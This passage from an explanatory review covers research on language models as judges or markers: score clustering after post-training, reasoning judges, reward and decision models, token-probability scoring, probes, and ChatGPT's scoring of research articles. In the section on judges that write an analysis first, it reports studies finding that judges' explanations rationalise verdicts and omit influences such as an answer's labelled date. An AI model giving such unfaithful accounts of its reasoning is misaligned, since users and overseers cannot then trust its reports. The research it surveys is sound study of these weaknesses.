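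These results are for English-to-German translations, where the clustering was strongest. Agreement is the Pearson correlation with human marks, which is 1 when the two sets of marks, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line.

| Model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
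| Llama | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

(The paper also prints 21.05 for Qwen in one place, the same figure as Llama's, apparently by mistake.)

After post-training, the models' scores clustered around 8, and their distributions had similar shapes even where those of the human scores differed. Gemma's scores became nearly useless, but the other three models' scores matched human scores slightly better than before. Agreement improved in 65 of the 76 combinations of model and dataset. Four of the nine declines were Gemma's on translations, and three were Llama's on grammar corrections.

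Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar comparisons and in 30 of the 36 for word difficulty, but in only 15 of the 28 for translation. For translations from Nepali and Sinhala, it either rose very little or fell. Sato and colleagues suggest this may be because these languages are rarer in post-training data. They could not trace the cause further because developers do not publish all of that data.

The even spread before post-training may be partly noise, as the researchers acknowledge. An average of ten random digits from 0 to 9 has a kurtosis of about −0.12, so a model that ignored the translation and scored at random would appear free of clustering. Mistral may have scored almost at random before post-training, since its agreement with people was only 0.04 on translations from English to Chinese. But Qwen's agreement was already 0.74 on Romanian to English, which random scores cannot explain.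 Kurtosis also misses some clustering, since a judge that gave half the translations a 7 and half an 8 would have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

Higher kurtosis went with lower agreement in both the translation and grammar tasks, with a correlation of −0.60. This is weak evidence that clustering caused the errors, because part of the correlation probably comes from the material. On English to German, the human marks were also bunched together, and the models did poorly even before post-training.

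The models other than Gemma tended to give their favourite score more often when the text was predictable. The strongest correlation between perplexity and use of the favourite score was −0.31, for Qwen. The favourite was usually a high mark, so number preference and likelihood bias may overlap here. However, predictable translations may also deserve high marks.

### Spreading the scores out again

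Sato and colleagues then tried three ways to undo the clustering. Raising the temperature flattened the distributions, but agreement with people was highest at the default settings, 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other models.

The second method weighted each of a model's ten answers by $q(y)/p(y)$ to make its scores look more like human scores. Here $p(y)$ is how often the model gives the score $y$ in general, and $q(y)$ is how often people do, estimated from other human-marked examples. On English to German translation, this cut Mistral's kurtosis from 52.9 to 3.4 but also lowered its agreement with people from 0.20 to 0.15, while Llama's agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.38. On English grammar corrections, the weighting cut Llama's kurtosis from 3.5 to 1.0, but its agreement fell from 0.18 to 0.02, so the scores lost nearly all their information.

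Changing the range of scores worked best. The table shows agreement with people on English grammar corrections.

| Model | After, 1–5 | After, 0–9 | After, 1–100 | Before, 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Llama | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Qwen | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The 1–5 range gave the least clustering for all four models tested, but not always the best agreement. On English to German, Gemma's agreement was higher with 1–100 than with 0–9, but only 0.14 compared with 0.08. No single range suited every model and task, so a user would need human-marked examples to choose one.

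These models have 7 or 8 billion weights and date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5-mini is newer, and its marks, described earlier, also cluster. But outsiders can't check whether post-training is the reason, because OpenAI has not released the version from before post-training.

### When the judge writes an analysis first

When a judge reasons in writing before it answers, the score depends on the analysis as well as on the work. With $w$ for the work, $z$ for the written analysis and $s$ for the score, the probability of a score becomes

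$$p(s\mid w) = \sum_z p(z\mid w)\,p(s\mid w, z).$$

The sum runs over every analysis the judge might write. An analysis can help a lot when marking takes several steps. To mark a proof, the judge can check each line, write down that line 6 divides by zero, and have that sentence in its context when it gives the score. Without the analysis, it would have to find the error in the single computation that produces the score.

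Writing an analysis first can also leave the probability of each score unchanged. Suppose a judge without reasoning gives an essay a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 2 with probability 0.2. With reasoning, it writes praise in 80% of runs, always followed by a 4, and criticism in the other 20%, always followed by a 2. Each score now comes with supporting reasons, but is just as likely as before.

Some experiments suggest that judges do write such justifications. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries and found that judges' explanations frequently rationalised the result, although the study covered only summaries and reported no confidence intervals. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts towards the answer labelled 2025, by 16 percentage points on stories and 30 on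 factual explanations. An explanation that discusses only clarity and detail would therefore omit the date's influence on the verdict.

### OpenAI's o1 and improbable answers

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the first major test of whether reasoning removes a model's bias toward probable text. They repeated some of their earlier experiments on a preview version of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. On shift ciphers such as rot-13, o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answers were the most probable text and 47% when they were the least probable. GPT-4 had managed 51% and 13% in the earlier study. So o1 was far more accurate, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was.

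The same pattern appeared when o1 reversed lists of words and in two other tasks. o1 also wrote more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. It did much better than older models on unusual versions of familiar tasks. For instance, it made acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first. But when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list into reverse alphabetical order less accurately than into alphabetical order.

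McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways reasoning could preserve the effect. The model generates its reasoning token by token, so the reasoning may drift towards probable text. And if the model considers several lines of reasoning, it may choose one partly because it leads to a familiar answer. In marking, the equivalent would be an analysis that drifts towards the comments people usually make about essays, though the study did not test marking. Models have also improved so much since September 2024 that the study's percentages no longer describe current models.

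### Judges with and without reasoning

Newer studies compare the same model, or closely related ones, as a judge with and without reasoning. The gains are largest where an answer is right or wrong. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports these accuracies, in percent:

| Test | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
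| JudgeBench (which answer is correct) | 84.4 | 93.1 | 65.6 | 84.0 |
| LLMBar (which answer follows the instructions) | 87.8 | 89.6 | 67.3 | 84.7 |
| RewardBench 2 (best of four answers) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 72.3 | 85.0 |

With 16 answers to choose from, GPT-5.6 ranked a correct one first 74.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.2% with it. But all the judges that write text had rank correlations of 0.43 or 0.44 with human ratings of helpfulness, whether or not they reasoned.

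In the same study, Subramanian also tested 14 judges that write no text, giving them a short reference answer to compare with each response. On JudgeBench, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. So on this kind of test, the benefit of reasoning seems to come mostly from working out the right answer. A teacher who supplies a mark scheme with the answers has already done that step, and an essay on whether Hamlet is mad has no such answer to work out.

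An earlier paper, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-weight model's score from 77% to 96% on mathematics and programming, but only from 84% to 88% on safety. With a detailed rubric and no reasoning, the same model scored 95% on safety. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, gained almost nothing from reasoning on safety or on the difficult chat questions, and stayed below 50% on both.

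Reasoning also made the 4-billion-weight judge more consistent when the researchers padded the worse answer or added irrelevant remarks. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found less protection when they compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. When they falsely told the models that most people preferred the worse answer, R1's accuracy on one set of preferences fell from 73% to 37%, and V3's fell from 70% to 25%. GPT-4o's accuracy, without reasoning, fell only from 76% to 65%. R1 was usually less affected on factual questions.

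The same study found that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning models more likely to choose the second one. The models seem to have learned this effect in their later training. The phrase has no bearing on quality, but it resembles the text they learn to write before they correct themselves.

There is less evidence about school work. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had five models mark 900 conversations in which pupils explained their answers to mathematics questions on Khan Academy, an online learning service. Three people had marked each conversation against a checklist. Frohn measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

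| Reasoning | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.701 | 0.713 | – |
| Low | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.760 | 0.710 | 0.794 |
| Medium | 0.743 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.788 |
| High | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.771 | 0.793 |

More reasoning helped on average, but the two smaller GPT models did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and the best model hardly changed. Frohn also cites a 2025 study by Yoshida in which the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini agreed with experts less than GPT-4o mini did on essays by learners of English, partly because they marked too generously. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) reports that reasoning models also score translations too generously and reason too much about easy cases. Training them on examples that imitate a human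 evaluator's steps reduced both problems.

None of these comparisons measures whether reasoning reduces likelihood bias. As for number preference, most of the judges in Chanwoo Kim and colleagues' reversal experiments wrote out their reasoning and still scored differently when the scale was reversed.

### Training a model to mark

Developers can also train a language model on experts' marks. In pretraining, a single mark hardly affects the average loss, as the earlier example showed. If training counts only the mark, the model is still predicting a token, but its loss now depends entirely on how well it predicts the mark an expert would give this piece of work. The critics' claim that training has no term for quality is weakest in this case, provided that the experts' marks track quality.

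The model can still rely on something that correlates with quality, such as length. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) note in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that models fine-tuned for judging show the familiar biases too.

### Scores without a digit token

A *reward model* goes further and has no digits to choose from. It is typically a language model whose text output developers have replaced with a single number. They train it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one, using

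$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If response A scores one unit higher than response B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A school would so have to decide separately which score earns a pass.

The critics' argument starts from the claim that the score is a next-token probability, which is false for such a model. The model produces no tokens, so it can't favour the token "4". But it is built from a pretrained language model and keeps some of what that model learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest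 thing ever is. Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships higher, and Llama-based models tended to rank words about achievement and freedom higher. In one case, two models had the same developer and the same preference data, but one gave its top score to "Love" and the other to "Freedom".

The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to these words. They then trained their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference between Gemma and Llama, but a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. The study tested one-word answers about values, so it doesn't show how much pretraining affects a reward model's score for an essay. It does show that a reward model's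 score can partly reflect next-token probabilities, even though the score isn't itself a next-token probability.

Reward models also share biases with other judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, was highly susceptible to several of the biases tested.

*Decision models*, which became available in September 2026, return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Jev, from TypeSafe, was the first to be widely used, and many of the others are fine-tuned language models. Decision models can return scores as well as choices, but *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) found that they used only parts of the scale, and that these parts varied with the model and the task. Scores can therefore cluster even when the model doesn't generate a digit.

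Lukassen and colleagues tested eight decision models on pairs of answers, and all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, which the text-writing judges of 2026 hardly did. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, though the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. Two of the decision models are based on Qwen3.8-27B, so they can be compared with it directly. A false claim about what most people preferred changed 6% of Qwen's own verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for the two decision models. The difference could be due to their extra training or to the fact that they don't write an explanation.

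Decision models and judges that reason in text also make many of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at the cases where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label. Three text-writing judges matched Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Raising the reasoning effort did not change this conclusion. Some of the human labels may be wrong, which would make the judges' errors look more alike than they are.

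## Does the model hold more information about quality than the score it prints?

A judge model computes many internal values and then a probability for every score on the scale, but greedy decoding keeps only the most likely score. Researchers have tried four ways to get more information from the judge: averaging the scores from repeated runs, calculating the expected score from the token probabilities, asking whether the work is good and taking the probability of "yes", and training a small classifier on the internal values.

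Much of the evidence comes from research assessment. Mike Thelwall, a professor of data science at the University of Sheffield, and his colleagues have spent several years comparing ChatGPT's scores for journal articles with expert judgements.

### Averaging repeated runs

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels score university research for originality, significance and rigour, from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading). In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, Thelwall (2024) gave GPT-4 the REF guidelines and had it score 51 of his own articles 15 times each. He had already scored the articles himself, and he included some that he had failed to publish or never tried to publish, so that the set would cover the whole scale.

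Single runs correlated with his marks at only 0.281 on average, but the mean of the 15 runs correlated at 0.509.

A short calculation shows where the improvement came from. Suppose each run's score is the article's long-run average, which varies between articles with variance $V_m$, plus a random error with variance $V_e$. Averaging $n$ runs leaves the first part alone and cuts the error variance to $V_e/n$. The correlation between any two runs is $\rho = V_m/(V_m+V_e)$. If one run has a correlation of $r_1$ with the human marks, the average of $n$ runs has a correlation of

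$$r_n = r_1\sqrt{\frac{V_m+V_e}{V_m+V_e/n}} = r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

Thelwall reports both $r_1$ and $\rho$, so we can compare the formula with the observed results. The last column gives the limit, $r_1/\sqrt{\rho}$, as the number of runs increases.

| Articles | One run | 15 runs, formula | 15 runs, actual | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 0.281 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.57 |
| The 34 he rated 2.5* or above | 0.102 | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.23 |
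| The 24 he rated 3* or above | 0.128 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.28 |

The formula is right to within 0.01 each time, so the whole gain seems to come from random errors cancelling out. The formula also implies that GPT-4 could not have exceeded about 0.57 on these articles, however many times Thelwall ran it. Among the better articles, even the averaged scores had no statistically significant relation to his marks.

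GPT-4's scores differed from Thelwall's by 0.802 on average, both before and after averaging. GPT-4 gave a 3* two-thirds of the time and never gave a 1*.

### What averaging leaves behind

Let $q$ be the score a piece of work deserves, $b$ a bias that affects every run on that work, and $e_i$ the random error in run $i$. The average of $n$ runs is

$$\bar{s} = q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

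Only the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. If $b$ is the same for all work, it doesn't change the order. If it varies, averaging can make a wrong order more certain. For example, suppose a plainly written essay deserves 3.6, and a formal one deserves 3.3 but gets a bonus of 0.5 for its style. Their long-run averages are 3.6 and 3.8. If the random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, the worse essay has the higher average 59% of the time after one run, 83% after 16 and 99% after 100.

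The likelihood bias and the preference for formal style described earlier would both behave like $b$. Any preference for certain numbers would too, which is why some researchers correct for it separately.

When a model always compresses the scale in the same way, the error is easier to correct. In a follow-up with the same 51 articles, *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, Thelwall (2024) gave GPT-4o only titles and abstracts and averaged 30 runs. The rank correlation with his own marks was about 0.67. (He cites 0.20 as the single-run correlation in the first study, but in that study 0.200 is the correlation for the averaged scores of the 34 better articles.) Each extra run helped less than the one before, and he suggests five are enough for general purposes.

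He converted the averages to his own scale by multiplying them by 2.05 and subtracting 3.4. An average of 3.0 becomes 2.75 and an average of 3.4 becomes 3.57, so differences between GPT-4o's averages correspond to differences about twice as large in his marks. The conversion cut the typical error from 0.62 to 0.50. Giving every article his mean mark would produce an error of about 0.72. The true error is probably larger than 0.50, because he fitted the conversion to the same articles he tested it on. He considers the converted scores too inaccurate for important decisions about single articles.

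### Reading the probabilities directly

When the prompt asks only for a digit, a user who can see the token probabilities can calculate the expected score from one run. Wang and colleagues compared the expected score with the most probable score for four judges, GPT-4o and three small open models, on pairs of answers with known human preferences. A judge received one point for scoring the preferred answer higher and half a point for a tie. The expected score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

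Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o gave both answers the same modal score in 17% of pairs. Its expected scores favoured the right answer in 72% of those pairs, while the modal scores received half credit for each tie. The difference adds $0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.50)$, or 3.7 of the 4.0 points of accuracy gained. Llama's modal scores tied in 35% of pairs, and its expected scores favoured the right answer in 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

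These tied pairs are good evidence that a score carries information beyond the most likely token. If the probabilities of the other digits were noise, the expected score would have favoured the right answer in about half of the ties.

Writing a brief explanation before the score made the distribution much narrower. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one, and Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. Where judges gave scores, the expected score was more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

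The variance of the scores for one piece of work, $w$, shows why this happens. With $z$ for the written analysis, it splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s\mid w) = E_z\big[\operatorname{Var}(s\mid w,z)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_z\big(E[s\mid w,z]\big).$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written an analysis. The second is the variation between the analyses it might have written. Token probabilities read at the end of one run show only the first. The earlier judge writes praise and a 4 in 80% of runs, and criticism and a 2 in the rest. Its expected score at the end of any one run is therefore either 4 or 2. Its average over many runs is 3.6, and to find that, a user has to repeat the whole run, including the analysis.

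Written analysis can still help. When Wang and colleagues asked judges to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them, the small models often depended on the analysis. Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one test when it gave no explanation. In Thelwall's follow-up, the prompt that asked for no justification was by far the worst of seven. He averaged 30 runs, so the variation between the analyses contributed to his scores.

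### Ties, compression and unstable marks

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about quality is lost in ordinary printed scores. They had 12 open models, including three that their developers had trained as judges, rate answers to 5,000 prompts. Each prompt came with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had rated better than the other. Each model scored every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

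Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40% to 50%. The judges also scored generously. On a scale from 1 to 10, some gave the worse answers an average of between 7 and 8.

The share of ties depended on the scale, and the effect of changing it is informative. These are the results for two of the judges, in percent of pairs:

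| Judge and scale | Better answer scores higher | Tie | Worse answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

Moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale reduced Llama's ties by 15.4 percentage points, and 11.1 of those points became preferences for the better answer. Llama therefore held information about quality that the five-point scale had hidden. InternLM's ties fell by 35.2 points, but these split almost evenly between right and wrong preferences, so the finer scale added no useful information and only made guesses look like distinctions.

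### The probability of "yes" and the classifier

Girrbach and colleagues then compared printed scores with three alternatives, including the expected score and the probability the judge assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was good.

Such a probability can put answers in the right order and still be a poor mark. If the logit of "yes" is higher than the logit of "no" by $d$, and no other token matters, then

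$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

An answer with $d = 0$ gets a probability of 0.5, one with $d = 4$ gets 0.982, and one with $d = 8$ gets 0.9997. The third still ranks above the second, but by less than 0.02. Most of the probabilities in the study were close to 0 or 1, which has little effect on choosing between two answers but lowers the correlation with graded marks.

The last method uses the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of its output tokens. The researchers recorded the activations just before the judge gave its rating, and trained a probe, like the one in the Othello experiment, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned for this task. The logit of "4" is also roughly a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, but with weights the model learned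 in its own training. Because the probe learns its weights separately, it can find information that the model computes but does not turn into the right digit.

The first number in each cell is the average accuracy on ten sets of answer pairs, and the second is the average correlation with graded marks on separate sets.

| Judge | Printed, 1–10 | Expected score | "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
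| Phi-4 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.80 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.53 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.52 | – |

For three of the four judges, the expected score picked the better answer more often than the printed score did, and matched graded marks about equally well. But Qwen3 14B's expected scores were far worse than its printed ones. When it ranked 22 answers to the same prompt, its expected scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.40 for its printed scores and 0.46 for the probe. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to badly calibrated logits. The judge had information about quality that its token probabilities didn't reflect, and a user without marked examples would not have known.

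The probes did well on pairs, but for Phi-4 and Qwen3 they matched graded marks less closely than the printed scores did. The researchers think that training the probes to separate good from bad pushes their outputs towards the extremes, as also happens with "yes".

It is also uncertain what the probes learned. In one version, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in the training data. In the other, the preferred answers came from stronger models and the rejected ones from weaker models, so a probe could succeed by recognising how strong models write. Several of the test sets also took their reference marks from GPT models. The probes were trained on labelled examples and the printed scores were not, so part of the probes' advantage may be a better fit to the labels. A classifier trained only on length and formatting would show how much of the result depends on the judge's activations.

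### Looking for biases inside the network

Activations also reflect irrelevant features. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the framing of answers to 4,500 questions while keeping the facts the same. For example, some versions carried a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, or a label attributing it to GPT-2, an old model. Unfavourable framing lowered the average score given by each of the seven judges, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 1 to 10. Favourable framing had much less effect.

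In three open models, the researchers compared the activations for the original and altered answers. The activations for the altered answers differed from the originals in directions that depended on the kind of framing, and these directions became more distinct in later layers. This part of the study is correlational, and a model has to represent a note about reviewers in some way to process it, whether or not the note changes the score.

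The researchers then intervened. They estimated a direction $v$ for each kind of framing, mainly from cases in which the score had fallen by at least two points, and changed the activations $h$ in one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Xu and colleagues tried this with three kinds of unfavourable framing. Adding the direction to an original answer lowered its score, as the framing had, and subtracting it from an altered answer brought the score close to its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. These directions therefore influence the score, which the comparison of activations could not establish. Xu and colleagues claim only that changing the directions is enough to shift the score, and they leave open whether the judge's bias normally arises this way.

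Part of the effect may also be a general push towards lower scores. When the researchers used the direction for a different kind of framing, the effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the right one, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random direction. They measured success mainly by how closely two distributions of scores matched, and also required a minimum level of rank-order agreement. A close match between distributions does not show that each answer returned to its earlier score.

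The same directions also helped predict which altered answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in the fitting, each answer that lost points was compared with answers that did not. A simple predictor gave the answer that lost points a higher risk in 82% of these pairs, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text. This result is also a correlation, but it is useful to anyone who runs an open model and wants to flag doubtful scores.

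The study implies that a judge's activations hold more information than its printed digit, but that some of the extra information is about who supposedly wrote the answer and what other people thought of it. A probe trained to extract a better score will learn to use this information if such things raised the marks it was trained on.

### Scoring 96,800 research articles

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, tested token probabilities on a much larger scale. They gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 96,800 articles that universities had submitted to the 2021 REF, and ran each prompt five times. The REF had destroyed its scores for individual articles, so they compared the model's scores with the average REF score of each article's department. Good departments produce some weak articles, so even a perfect marker's scores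 would not reach a correlation of 1 with these averages.

In one of their examples, the model gave a 3* a probability of 0.9968, a 2* 0.0032 and a 4* 0.00005, for an expected score of 2.997. In another, it printed a 3 in all five runs, while the expected score varied between 3.08 and 3.18. The two articles would tie on printed score, but the second had the higher expected score in every run.

Weighting by token probabilities gave the highest correlation in 24 of the REF's 34 fields, and those 24 contained 98% of the articles. The overall gain over the ordinary prompt was slight. The ordinary prompt let the model write a report with its score, while getting the probabilities required a short prompt. When the researchers used only the most likely score from the short prompt, it did worse than the ordinary prompt, so the gain must have come from the weighting. In the arts and humanities, weighting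 was the best method in only three of ten fields.

The researchers also asked the model to state the chance of each score as a percentage, and averaged the scores with those weights. This made the agreement substantially worse. More than half of the replies were identical: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*. Almost all the replies gave 1* a 10% chance, although the model never awarded that score. Thelwall and Yang suggest that the model was choosing "a likely pattern" with little regard for the article.

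The critics' description fits these percentages well. A list like 10, 20, 40, 30 is plausible text about an article, and the model writes nearly the same list whatever the article contains. But the same model's token probabilities varied with the article in a way that agreed with the experts. A user who wants to know how uncertain a judge is should read its token probabilities or repeat the run rather than ask it.

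### Differences between fields

The correlation between ChatGPT's scores and research quality varies widely by field. Thelwall and Yaghi (2025), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, took up to 200 articles from each field, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest-scoring, and averaged GPT-4o-mini's scores over 30 runs. The rank correlation between these scores and the departmental averages was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine. Leaving out the mid-scoring departments makes these correlations higher than they would be for a whole field.

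The result for clinical medicine barely changed when the researchers repeated the test with a partly new sample, so random error can't explain it. They suggest that clinical trial researchers avoid overstating their findings because doctors may act on them, and that this caution leads the model to underrate the importance of their work. The anomaly may be specific to those departments. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) found that the model's scores rose with citation counts in every field, including medicine.

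Newer models do better. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) compared ChatGPT's scores for 107,212 articles with citation rates, the usual quantitative evidence in research assessment. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with departmental quality in 33 of 34 fields. They correlated more strongly than long-term citation rates in 21 fields and short-term rates in 26, and physics was the clearest exception. When averaged over whole departments, GPT-5 mini's scores did better than citations in 31 fields, with correlations as high as 0.905. Errors on single articles largely cancel out in a departmental average, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the model would score one paper. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) cites similar positive results for Gemini 1.5 Flash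 and the open model Gemma 3 27B.

The departmental averages are public, which weakens every comparison with them. The REF results may have been in a model's training data, and the model might link an article's title to a university and mark the article accordingly. Thelwall and Yaghi think this unlikely, because the prompts named no university, the correlations varied so much between fields, and the model's reports never mentioned a department's standing. The last reason is weak, since judges' explanations can leave out what influenced them. The 51 articles provide better evidence, because Thelwall had never shown anyone his marks for them or uploaded those marks to an AI system. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with his marks, which a leak of departmental scores can't explain, though the marks are one person's opinion of his own work.

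### Quality, or something that goes with it?

The evidence so far is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a model tracks quality, but it fits much better with the view that the model tracks something correlated with quality. Suppose the model responds only to how confidently an abstract presents its findings, and that this confidence has a correlation of 0.7 with true quality. If the experts' marks have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, and their errors are unrelated to confidence, the model's scores will still have a correlation of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ with the experts' marks, which is about the limit for GPT-4 on the 51 articles.

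In Thelwall's follow-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged scores correlated with his marks at 0.67 when the model had the abstracts, 0.63 when it had most of the full text, and 0.43 when it had only the titles. A title indicates something about how important a topic is but almost nothing about rigour, so the model must have been using clues about which topics good articles tend to cover.

The high correlation in psychology has a similar problem. The top department, at Imperial College London, had submitted mostly neuroscience, while the lowest-scoring departments had submitted work closer to social science, such as a study of psychotherapists working remotely. A model that gave laboratory research higher scores regardless of quality would have separated the two groups. Thelwall and Yaghi raise this possibility themselves and think the scores may rest largely on what authors claim in their abstracts.

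Thelwall tested that idea in his first study with a fake paper. He took an article that he would have given 1.5* and changed two words throughout, so that it compared the citation impact of human surgeons with that of squirrels. GPT-4 gave it 4* and praised its rigorous methodology. When he asked separately whether squirrels can write academic articles, GPT-4 said no. The model had the information it needed to reject the paper, but its score did not reflect it. This was a single test of a model that is now old, but it used a paper whose quality was lower than its claims implied, and GPT-4's score matched the claims.

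Averaging repeated runs cannot correct an error that occurs in every run. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study by Thelwall and colleagues of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. GPT-4o-mini wrote 30 reports on each article, 6,510 in total, and none mentioned the problem. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three major models could rarely identify retracted articles without web access.

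The best evidence that judges track more than correlates such as confident wording comes from tasks where quality means being right. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, using the expected score improved accuracy most on the mathematics and programming part of RewardBench. Without written explanations, GPT-4o's accuracy there rose from 80.3% to 88.0%, and Llama's from 64.8% to 81.9%. Confident wording is less useful for telling a working program from a broken one, although right and wrong answers can also differ in style. Essays and research papers have no answer key, so a similar test for them would need pairs in which the weaker piece makes the bolder claims.

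## Do the marks put people's work in the right order?

A program that knew only the usual marks at a university could get the average and spread right without reading any of the work, but it would rank the work at random. Rank-order agreement is therefore a good test of the critics' argument. The test also depends on the human markers agreeing with each other, since no model can agree closely with an order that they don't share.

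### Five models on physics questions and plots

Yeadon and colleagues ran this test at Durham University with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The models marked four sets of work that humans had also marked: 771 answers to university exam questions, 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, 1,400 scientific plots, and a set of short essays. The prompts asked for a mark without an explanation. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations between a single model's marks and the human marks.

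| Work | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution supplied | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| School and textbook questions, correct solution | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| School and textbook questions, false solution | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Plots (three models) | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Essays, no guidance | −0.01 | 0.15 |
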